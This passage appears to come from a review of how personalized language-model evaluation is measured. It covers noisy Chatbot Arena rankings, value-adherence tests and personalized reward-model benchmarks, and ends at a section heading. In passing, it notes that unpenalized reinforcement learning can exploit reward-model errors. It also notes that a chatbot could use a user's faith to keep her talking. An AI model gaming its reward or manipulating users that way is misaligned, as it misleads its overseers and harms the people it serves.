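The best-known claim about differences between individual users depends on small samples of this kind. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used public votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether the overall ranking of models reflects individual users' preferences. Of 13,383 users, it kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users asked an average of 59 different questions each, ranging from 25 to 380.

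For each user, the researchers ranked up to 20 models from that person's votes alone and compared the result with the ranking based on everyone's votes. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For rankings from the Bradley-Terry model, the correlation averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of users. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users, and *SlopBench* (2026) cites the figure as evidence that rankings depend on who votes.

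The researchers also used the same votes to rank the models with Elo, a chess rating system that moves points from the loser to the winner after each match. The average correlation was 0.43.

Noise could account for much of the gap between these figures and 1. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a user with 59 votes has never compared most of those pairs, and each model appears in only about six votes. Even if the votes were spread evenly, each Bradley-Terry score would have a standard error of about 0.8, almost as large as the lead of a model that beats an average rival 70% of the time.

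As a rough test, suppose that all users had identical preferences and that the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. A user's estimated scores would correlate with the true ones at only about 0.7 after 59 votes, and about 0.55 after 25. Ties and uneven pairings would lower these figures. Elo's 0.43 is therefore compatible with some real disagreement between users, but the amount can't be determined from it.

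Ordinary sampling noise does not fully explain the Bradley-Terry result of 0.04. Unrelated preferences do not explain it either, because they would also leave the Elo rankings uncorrelated with the overall ranking. Every model starts with the same Elo rating for each user, and only that user's votes change it. The ratings therefore contain no aggregate towards which Elo could smooth individual differences, as Gârbacea and colleagues suggest it does.

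More likely, the Bradley-Terry fit breaks down with so few votes. A model that won both of its matches gets an infinite score unless the software caps scores. If a user never compared any model in one group with any in another, the votes don't determine how to order the two groups.

Gârbacea and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.10 for the average, but this reflects only variation between users and does not correct for the noise that lowers every user's correlation. To correct for that noise, the researchers would need a baseline, which they could create, for example, by randomly assigning the same votes to 115 imaginary users. If the real users' rankings were further from the overall ranking than the imaginary users', the difference would be evidence of personal preferences. They could also split each real user's votes in half and check whether the two halves gave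 similar rankings.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) made this kind of comparison for groups. Splitting Arena votes by language produced much larger differences in the rankings than splitting them at random. This is better evidence that preferences vary, but it concerns differences between language groups rather than individuals.

Most Arena data can't settle the question for individuals. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that the votes in a more recent release are anonymous and that the only information about groups is the language of the prompt.

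Even a reliable difference between two users' rankings may not reflect a difference in taste. A programmer and a novelist might like the same qualities in an answer but rank models differently because some models are better at code. Gârbacea and colleagues found that using the topics and style of a user's questions to predict that user's ranking reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with guessing the average ranking. However, they measured this on only 18 users and chose their networks' design based on performance on the same 18, so the gains are probably overstated.

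### When a changed answer is a new preference

The calculations so far have treated every changed answer as a slip, but sometimes the person now wants something different. A personal model should average over slips but stop relying on preferences that no longer hold.

The direction of the changes can help distinguish slips from a new preference, since slips should go both ways and a new preference should move answers mostly one way. In the study of annoying phrases, one annotator's repeated labels changed to "annoying" three times and from "annoying" four times, as expected from slips. The other annotator's labels changed to "annoying" twice and never back, but two changes are too few to interpret. If slips were equally likely in either direction, six reversals would all go the same way, such as towards the shorter answer, only 3% of the time.

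A one-sided change can also come from a shift in how a person applies the labels. The second annotator called 5.6% of recent phrases annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The segment boundaries were much the same and the labels followed a similar sequence, but the two sequences were offset by one step. This difference was systematic, but it hardly shows that the expert's opinion of the myths had changed.

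The time between two judgements is another clue to whether an inconsistent answer reflects a new preference or a slip. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people agreed with themselves less as the interval grew, over a few days in one and a month in the other. Either new preferences or forgetting the first answer would have this effect. A third judgement can help, since a new preference should persist and a slip should usually disappear, but it requires another label.

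Some changes depend on the situation. A person may want a long answer after a worrying diagnosis and still prefer short ones in general. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for using remembered preferences, therefore distinguishes whether a preference is still valid from whether it applies to the current request. In 99% of 400 situations, its two annotators agreed about whether the preference applied. Real cases are probably less clear, because the prompt may not mention the circumstances that matter.

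In other cases, participants may have had no settled preference to change. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave an identical exchange scores that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 involved no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 involved a preference formed on the spot. For example, one participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as balanced or evasive. The researchers judged the cases from the content and scores, without asking the participants, so they could not rule out other reasons.

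When people change their choices within a few days, it probably doesn't reflect a lasting change in what they want in most cases. The ten people in the memory study changed about a third of their choices after three days, but nearly all of PRISM's returning participants still endorsed their general instructions after two years. The two measures are very different, however.

Over longer periods, real changes in a person's preferences can lead to the wrong model scoring higher on a test. Suppose a fifth of a person's preferences have reversed since they labelled the test pairs, and 80% of those labels matched their preferences at the time. A model that follows all their current preferences would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, while a model that follows their old ones would score 80%.

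## Measuring adherence to a person's values

Suppose Ruth, a practising Catholic, tells a chatbot that her father died last month and she can't concentrate, and asks what to do. She likes short answers, and her faith matters a great deal to her. The length of the answer is easy to check, because a program can count the words and Ruth can tell at a glance if there are too many. It is harder to check whether the answer respects her faith. A suggestion to pray might comfort her or strike her as presumptuous, and an answer that never mentions religion might still suit her if she already talks to her priest.

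*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes values, which are what a person considers important, from preferences, which are what a person selects over something else. A choice between two answers directly records a preference, so held-out comparisons are a natural test of preferences. But the choice is only indirect evidence about values, because the answers usually differ in more than the values they reflect.

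In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show how strong those other influences are by reanalysing 29,347 answers that PRISM's participants had scored. With other measured features held constant, answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Statements about broader priorities were much harder to connect to scores.

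To test whether an answer respects a person's values, a researcher has to complete three steps, any of which can fail on its own: finding out what the person values, working out what those values imply for the question, and deciding whether the answer is consistent with those implications.

### Finding out what a person values

Ruth could fill in the questionnaire that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work and gives scores that can be compared between people. But a high score for tradition doesn't show which tradition a person follows, so Ruth could have the same profile as a devout Muslim, who would want a different answer about grief.

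People's general statements may also be a poor guide to their reactions. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety, creativity and whether a model reflects their values or cultural perspectives. After each conversation, they rated their favourite opening answer on the same attributes and reported how much each had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found these later ratings were only weakly correlated with the importance people had stated in advance.

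People may still have reported what they want accurately. Someone who values creativity may get only dull answers, and someone who values safety may never discuss anything dangerous. Kirk and colleagues mention both explanations, and add that people may find it hard to state preferences in the abstract or may say what they think researchers want to hear.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether people who gave an attribute higher priority rewarded it more in their scores. The result depended on how they measured the attribute. When they used features of the text, such as the similarity between an answer and the participant's description of their own values, stated priorities made no detectable difference on average. When they used other participants' ratings of the model that wrote the answer, priorities mattered, but only by about 0.9 points out of 100 for a one-standard-deviation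 difference in both the stated priority and the ratings. This second measure suits factuality better than values, since a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect Ruth's.

PRISM's participants also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. On average, they rated the importance of value alignment at 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Some wrote that they wanted a neutral model, and others that they wanted one to challenge their views. For these people, an answer that mirrors their values could be a failure of personalization.

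Ruth could instead describe her values in her own words, which would at least reveal that she is Catholic. But many people's descriptions hardly distinguish them from others. Honesty, hard work and empathy were common themes in PRISM's self-descriptions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions. Many didn't realize this and delegated to the less accurate version. The paper leaves for future work the cases where stated and revealed preferences genuinely diverge, which are the hard cases for values.

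The remaining option is to infer Ruth's values from her choices. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write a short description of the values behind some of a person's ratings. A second model then used this "value profile" to predict the person's other ratings. The paper measured how much the profile reduced prediction loss, compared with the reduction from using the original ratings. For example, if the loss were 0.69 with no information about the person, 0.60 with the original ratings and 0.627 with the profile, the profile would have kept 70% of the useful information. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. Results on PRISM were too noisy to conclude much.

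Ruth could read such a profile and correct it, which she could not do with a list of numerical weights. She might need to correct it, because different values can explain the same choices. If she picked several answers that mentioned prayer, the profile might describe her as religious when she only liked their gentle tone. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and leave open how well people feel the profiles represent them.

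### Working out what a value implies for a prompt

Even with an accurate profile, the system must decide which values matter for a given question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a language model to rate the relevance of each of 19 values to the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply each rating by the user's score for that value, measured relative to the user's average. They then tell the answering model to stress the two values with the highest products and play down relevant values that the user ranks below average.

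Suppose Ruth scores 1.2 on tradition, 0.9 on caring for people close to her, and 0.5 on security. Her question mentions her father but not her faith, so the classifier might rate the relevance of caring at 1, security at 0.5 and tradition at 0. Multiplying each score by its rating gives 0.9, 0.25 and 0, so the system stresses caring and security. If the classifier had rated tradition at 0.5, the product would have been 0.6, and the system would have stressed caring and tradition. Her strongest value can therefore be left out because of a relevance rating that isn't personalized to her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recognize that the same situation can raise different values for different people, and suggest personalizing the relevance labels too.

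Selecting values still works better than giving the model the user's full profile. In the paper's tests on a small Llama model, the rank correlation between a user's values and the values expressed in the answers was 0.13 both without personalization and when the model knew only the user's demographics. It was 0.29 with the full profile and 0.37 with the selected values. Adding a small set of trained weights for each selected value raised it to 0.52.

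In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in models that choose between answers. They built 288 simulated users from World Values Survey responses and preferences for four aspects of style, such as warmth and length. The values came from the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions that Zhang and colleagues also used. Six reward models and LLM judges then picked the answer that suited each user. The best reached at most 75% accuracy with the full profile, which included about 200 statements about values, and over 99% with only the relevant facts. The second figure is high partly because the team kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 succeeded with those facts. The gap still shows that the models struggled to find the relevant facts in a long profile.

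Without information about the user, all six models favoured answers that gave God little importance. When a user's values and style pointed to different answers and the prompt didn't rank them, the models favoured style by about 33 percentage points on average. They would therefore tend to favour a short secular answer over a longer one that drew on Ruth's faith.

### Deciding whether an answer honours the value

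Poole and Jahanbakhsh decided against asking users whether an answer reflects their values, because users might confuse this with other qualities that personalization changes. Ruth might say that an answer reflects her values just because it is kind or well written.

They instead had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6, and compared the order of these ratings with the user's own ranking. Suppose Ruth ranks her relevant values as tradition, caring and self-direction. An answer rated 5, 4 and 2 on them gets a perfect rank correlation of 1. An answer rated 4, 6 and 2 gets only 0.5 because it stresses caring over tradition, although a grieving person might well prefer it. The correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so ratings of 4, 3 and 2 would score 1 as well. The researchers therefore also report a measure that compares the relative strength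 of the values.

Another limitation is that the measure covers only the values that the relevance classifier marks as relevant, and the same classifier determines which values the answer should stress. If the classifier doesn't mark Ruth's faith as relevant to her grief, the answer will probably leave religion out, and the measure will not penalize the omission.

As a check, 51 people each rated the values expressed in ten answers. Their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.48. Stressing the selected values raised people's ratings of those values by only 0.19 points on the six-point scale, from 4.44 to 4.62 (figures are rounded). The effect was statistically significant, but readers might hardly notice it. Participants judged which values the answers expressed, not whether the answers fitted their own values.

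Yun and colleagues had twenty participants exchange messages with a chatbot for a month, then spend two hours judging a language model's account of their values. The model also predicted their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. Its predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well overall, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Participants cared about the forcefulness of a reply written in their name as well as its content, and were more willing to accept one that was as forceful as they would have been.

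By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that the model had understood theirs, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a mistaken description of themselves. Asking users directly avoids relying on an outsider to interpret their values, but it needs a safeguard against this effect, such as mixing in profiles written for other people.

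### Tests of groups and tests of individuals

The best-known early tests compare language models' answers with opinion polls. OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023) uses questions from US surveys to compare models with demographic groups, and GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus et al., 2023) compares them with the populations of different countries. Because both tests measure agreement with groups, a model can match a group perfectly and still be wrong about many of its members, as in the earlier example of coffee and tea drinkers.

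In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) updated this kind of test with 101 questions from the World Values Survey and four newer models. They measured the distance between a model's answers and a country's on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a particular country reduced the distance by only 0.007, from 0.343 to 0.336. Asking the model to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced the distance by 0.073. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two prompts reduced it by 0.018 and 0.019, respectively.

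GPT-5.4 could therefore predict a country's values much better than it adapted to a user from that country. This gap may be reasonable, since the prompt didn't ask it to adapt and a user's nationality is weak evidence of their beliefs. But it means a test of prediction can't replace a test of personalization.

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) used the same survey to test predictions about individuals. It gave models some of a person's answers and had them predict others. The leading models at the time were right 55% to 65% of the time. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of questions a person has to answer. It repeatedly asks the question that should reveal most about the person's other answers, and stops when more questions would add little. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire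 and kept 94% of the improvement from using all of a person's recorded answers.

That is a large saving, but success is again measured mostly by accuracy in predicting more survey answers. Knowing Ruth would agree that God is important in her life doesn't settle what to tell her about her father. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) notes that researchers know little about whether changes in a model's survey answers carry over to its behaviour in other settings.

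Even a test on individuals may mainly measure group membership. When Sorensen and colleagues used OpinionQA's data to predict individual answers, sorting people into eight types worked about as well as giving each person their own profile. Two types preserved 51% of the useful information. With four, some closely followed the liberal-conservative divide. A model could therefore do well on these questions by guessing someone's politics while learning little else about them.

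Some tests built on Schwartz's values don't involve a user. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for example, converts a model's answers to 242 survey items into scores on ten values. Such scores may show that a model leans secular by default, but not whether it can set that leaning aside for a user like Ruth.

| Test | Whom it concerns | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA | Groups | Matching a population's survey answers |
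| Wedgwood and colleagues | Countries | Moving towards a country's survey answers |
| *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* | Individuals | Predicting a person's other survey answers |
| VISTA, by Xu and colleagues | Individuals | Mostly predicting a person's other survey answers |
| Value profiles, by Sorensen and colleagues | Individuals | Predicting a person's other ratings |
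| EVALUESTEER, by Ghate and colleagues | Simulated individuals | Picking the answer that fits a profile |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Individuals' real profiles | Expressing values in the person's order of priority |
| Yun and colleagues | Individuals | The person's own judgement, and agreement with their questionnaire |

### Choices, considered values or welfare

These tests give conflicting results partly because their designers disagree about what a personal model should aim for. One possible target is the person's choices. The best argument for it is that choices come from the person, so nobody else has to decide what is good for them. The person also doesn't have to put their wishes into words. On this view, a model succeeds if it predicts which answers Ruth will pick, or produces answers that she picks over others.

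The main objection is that choices reflect more than values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that they also reflect impulse, social pressure and addiction, and that a ranking of options does not record the reasons behind it. Ruth might choose an answer late at night because it is soothing, then wish the next day that it had reminded her of what she believes about death.

Supporters of considered values would therefore give more weight to what Ruth endorses on reflection. Sorensen and colleagues link this idea to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Ruth could read a profile inferred from her choices, remove what she doesn't endorse, and reconsider choices that conflict with the rest. Success would mean she still endorses both the profile and the answer after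 thinking about them. But people may endorse an idealized picture of themselves and then dislike the resulting answers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that preferences fail to capture the content of human values, but proposes aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with each person's own values. Everyone affected would negotiate those standards. Ruth's values could shape the answer only as far as the role allows.

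The third candidate is the person's welfare. The best argument for it is that an answer can please Ruth and agree with her values while leaving her worse off. Yun and colleagues warn of systems that understand a person's values but don't serve their welfare, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that answers fitted to someone's values are probably more persuasive. A chatbot could use Ruth's faith to keep her talking when she would do better to see her family. Success would then mean that Ruth copes better over the following months.

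Welfare is also the hardest target to measure. Ruth can't both receive an answer and not receive it, so researchers would have to assign different systems to many people at random and follow them over time. That could show which system helps people on average, but not whether it helped Ruth. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as coping well, which is the kind of outside judgement that people who favour using choices as the target want to avoid. Some studies use "welfare" for something much easier to collect. In one of PRISM's analyses, Kirk and colleagues measure the welfare a model provides by its average rating or by how often people chose it, so in practice they are measuring the first target.

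The choice of target usually matters little for tastes. If Ruth picks short answers, she will probably also say on reflection that she likes them, and they are unlikely to harm her. For values, the targets can give different results. To find out how often they do, researchers could ask her which of two answers she likes better and which one fits her values better. The two answers should be similar in length and tone, so that style doesn't determine both choices. Most of the time goes into reading the answers, so the second question would add little to the cost of the label.

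## Benchmarks for personalized reward models

The usual test of a personalized reward model gives it a user, a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better for that user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the model scores the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50%. Many papers, including that one, run the test on constructed or simulated preferences. The benchmarks below start from data about real people, but a high score on them doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned anything about an individual.

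General benchmarks can't show whether a reward model adapts to individual users. The best known is RewardBench. Its successor, RewardBench 2, contains 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). In nearly all of them, the model must pick the one good answer out of four. The right answer is the same for everyone, and the model gets no information about the user. On a question of taste, such as whether coffee is better than tea, this kind of test would have to mark some users' preferences as wrong.

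### PersonalRewardBench

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark built from user choices in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It includes only users with at least five labelled pairs and only prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalization. The pairs were then filtered to those on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This left 1,338 pairs from 131 Arena users (a median of 7 per user) and 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM users (a median of 22).

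The last filter may not reliably identify pairs where the choice depends on personal taste. Judges may disagree because people would too, or because the two answers are about equally good. Most pairs have a label from only one user, so the data can't show whether another user would have chosen differently.

SynthesizeMe, the method in the same paper, turns a user's labelled pairs into text for an LLM judge's prompt. A language model predicts which answer the user chose in each pair and writes an explanation. The method keeps an explanation only if the prediction was correct and the explanation helps predict the user's other choices. The model then summarizes the remaining explanations as a persona. The judge's prompt contains the persona and, as examples, the most informative of the user's past choices.

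The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with no information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on pooled choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Same reward model with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the judge, and on Arena each additional labelled pair from a user raised accuracy by about 0.8 points. But training a reward model on all users' choices helped far more. Adding personas to that model raised accuracy by less than a point, well within the margins of error of about 5 points on Arena and 1.7 on PRISM. Even after the filtering, most of what the models could predict was common to many users.

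The personas were also fairly generic. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each PRISM persona with what the participant had said they wanted from a model. With the 70B model, 56% of personas strongly matched the right participant, while 46% to 47% strongly matched a randomly chosen one.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates a separate persona and scoring rubric for each situation. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 2.31% on personalized reward benchmarks. Averaging several rubrics for the same user, along with scores based on similar users' preferences, added about 3%.

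### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but was built very differently. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions that people posted online about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with a rubric of about five points that the asker would want an answer to cover. Ten relevant earlier posts by the same person serve as the user profile.

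Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, with the profile in the prompt for both. The prompt for the chosen answer listed the rubric's points as things the user expected to see, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as things to avoid.

In the paper's example, a doctoral student is bored and asks whether to tell the supervisor. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and suggests proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer recommends changing direction but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor. A reader could tell which answer responds to the question without knowing anything about the student. Such pairs are probably not rare, because the example is the first item in its subset rather than one picked for effect.

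Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and scored each from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated any answers they criticized. On the personal rubric, chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subjects, and rejected answers averaged 1.44 to 1.49. Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user. However, the rejected answers also scored lower on general quality. They averaged 4.55 to 4.72 for factuality, 4.50 to 4.63 for relevance and 4.30 to 4.55 for helpfulness, while the chosen answers averaged at least 4.89 on all three.

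That difference could let a model score well above chance without knowing anything about the user. On society and culture, the gap in helpfulness was 0.67 points. If it came from one-point differences in two-thirds of the pairs, a model that picked the more helpful answer in those pairs and guessed on the rest would score 83%. If it came from two-point differences in a third of the pairs, the model would score 67%. The annotators could see the rubric, so some of the gap may just reflect how well they thought each answer met it.

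In LaMP-QA, the people who asked the questions never judged the answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that each prompt comes from a different user, who has a history but no preference labels. Methods that learn from a person's past comparisons therefore lack the data they need, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), an earlier benchmark, uses personas expanded from 20 real profiles and also has no actual users to ask.

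### High scores without a profile

Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best score on Personalized RewardBench, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It scored 75.5% on society and culture and 72.4% on arts and entertainment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. Ma and colleagues present these results as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization.

By default, though, the models don't receive the profile, so the reported accuracies measure how well a model picks the intended answer without information about the user. Ma and colleagues leave the profile out because ordinary reward models learn from prompts and answers alone, and adding ten old posts lowered the models' accuracy. They also trained a "planner" to predict the rubric from the question and the posts. With the predicted rubric, reward models regained the lost accuracy and often scored higher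 than they had without a profile.

Across five methods and three subjects, training reward models to use the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. In every subject, the best of these trained models was one that didn't use the profile.

Ma and colleagues explain the above-chance scores by an overlap between personal rubrics and qualities that most people value, such as clear structure and practical advice. This is plausible, but it means much of the score does not reflect personalization. They argue that the remaining errors reflect truly personal preferences, because Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% with the real rubric. But that rubric was used to write the two answers, so the result shows only that a judge can tell them apart when given the rubric. It does not show that anyone could infer the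 rubric from the user's posts, so some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable.

The team also checked whether writing style revealed which answers were chosen. Simple classifiers that used only features such as function words or sentence length identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. This is above chance, although the classifiers had trained on similar pairs, and most of the signal is still in the content. Rewording every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, but this result is hard to interpret because the accuracies before rewording differ by up to 6.5 points from those in the main results. Rewording also preserves differences in substance, including an answer's failure to address the question.

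### From benchmark score to later performance

A reward model is useful if it leads a language model to give better answers. Ma and colleagues tested whether six reward models did this for a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In best-of-16 sampling, the language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In a second test, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored higher. A larger Qwen model then graded the answers against the users' rubrics.

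| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 2 | 2 |

For Personalized RewardBench, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and later performance was 0.26 with best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with reinforcement learning. For PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.03 on the Arena pairs, and 0.09 and 0.14 on the PRISM pairs. The comparison favored Personalized RewardBench, however, because the grader used the same questions and rubrics that had defined that benchmark's right answers.

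With only six models, even a correlation of 0.37 is weak evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would occur about a quarter of the time. Most of the mismatch comes from InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark and second in both later tests, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected it. Without this model, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, but there is no good reason to exclude it.

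Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy is based on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject, which gives margins of error of only about three points. The individual accuracies are therefore fairly reliable, but the comparison between rankings still includes the same number of models. Ma and colleagues also emphasize NDCG, which gives most weight to the top places and reaches 0.92 to 0.93 out of 1. The benchmark put the best model first, which accounts for about two-thirds of the maximum score.

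Another weakness of the reinforcement learning results is that the team trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which guards against exploiting the reward model's errors. On arts and entertainment, training with InternLM2 20B reduced the grade from 0.123 to 0.007. The ranking may therefore depend more on how easily the language model can exploit each reward model than on how well the reward model judges personal preferences.

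### A benchmark built from users' choices

URM-Bench, from *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), takes its labels from the users themselves. It contains 800 pairs from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, collected when users chose between two answers or asked the assistant to regenerate one. Each user has a profile of seven coarse facts: age group, region, education, stage of life, device price, how much they use AI, and how they usually give feedback.

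The best reward model scored 76.9% without the user's profile and 81.9% with it. Nearly all the improvement came on the 400 pairs in which the preferred answer better suited the user's style or a long-term preference. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 76.0% on the style pairs and from 78.5% to 84.5% on the long-term preference pairs. It didn't change on pairs that depended on the user's current state or underlying need. Eighteen general-purpose models, which scored between 55% and 65% without the profile, also improved mainly on the style pairs.

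Hong and colleagues tested whether the profile's content mattered. Replacing the profile with meaningless text changed the best model's overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, but reversing all seven facts in it changed overall accuracy by 7.3 points and accuracy on style by 17.4 points. The model therefore used the profile's content. A stricter test of whether it interpreted technical proficiency correctly showed no significant effect.

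This is better evidence of personalization than the scores on Personalized RewardBench, but the human baseline complicates it. Ten paid annotators reviewed the conversations without the profiles and picked the user's preferred answer 82.7% of the time overall and 80.7% on style. If strangers can do this well without the profile, most of the preferences were widely shared, and the profile may have helped the model identify answers that people could pick without it.

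### Swapping profiles between users

A more direct test keeps the prompt and answers the same and replaces the user's profile with somebody else's. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model wasn't using anything specific to the user. The general quality of the answers can't cause a drop in accuracy, because the answers don't change.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to reward factorization. The study split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then scored each user's held-out comparisons with the weights of another user chosen at random. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the other user's weights did about as well as the user's own. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part also made no detectable difference, even though the typical user in that sample had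 supplied 225 pairs.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On simulated users with opposed tastes, a user's own weights scored 40 percentage points higher than another user's. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with half the users on each side, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real preferences may be weaker, or take a form that their model can't represent.

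They also found a bug in the code Bose and colleagues released for LoRe. It stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the right answer by its punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug affected their published results. The affected results probably include the ten-point gain on PRISM that later disappeared in a rerun. A profile swap would have exposed the problem, since the model could still use punctuation to pick the preferred answer when given another user's weights.

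Replacing a person's history with a random user's can also exaggerate the effect of personalization, because the two histories are usually about different subjects. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) measured this in a system that uses a person's past articles to sort news articles into categories. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points with a random user's history, by 3.6 points with a similar user's, and by 0.9 points with a history assembled from other people's articles to match the original in category and wording. For people who were not in the training data, using their own history instead of a similar user's raised accuracy by 0.65 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

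Hiding the history from a model trained to use it can also overstate how much the history helps. When Romanova and colleagues did this, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, but a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points worse than the one trained with them. The larger figure partly measures the harm of removing an input the model had learned to use. News categories depend on topic more than most preferences do, so the effects may differ in size for reward models, but the same problem can arise.

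*Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces a user's records with other people's records matched on task, content, relevance and length, and counts only the improvement that the user's own records provide over the matched ones. *AdaptArena* (2026), which tests agents that carry out tasks on websites, swaps histories between the users with the most contradictory preferences. The agents' success rate fell to between 7.5% and 9.0%, close to their rate without a profile. This shows that the agents used the histories, but users with opposite preferences are easier to tell apart than users with similar ones.

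A gain over a judge with no examples is harder to interpret. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 judgements from each of 21 trained annotators on helpfulness and from each of 21 on harmlessness, with ten people in both groups. An LLM judge then predicted each person's judgements from up to eight of their earlier ones, sometimes with their spoken reasons. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge without examples. Some of that gain may come from seeing examples of the task, regardless of who judged them. Annotators could also declare a tie, so some may come from learning when a person does so rather than which answers they like.

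A benchmark could combine these safeguards by using pairs of people who chose differently between the same two answers. A model that ignores the user makes the same prediction for both people, so it is right about only one of them and scores 50% however well it judges quality. Community Alignment could supply such pairs wherever several people judged the same answers. Some of the disagreements would be mistakes, so the benchmark would also need repeated judgements to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach.

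## Benchmarks for personalized answers and conversations

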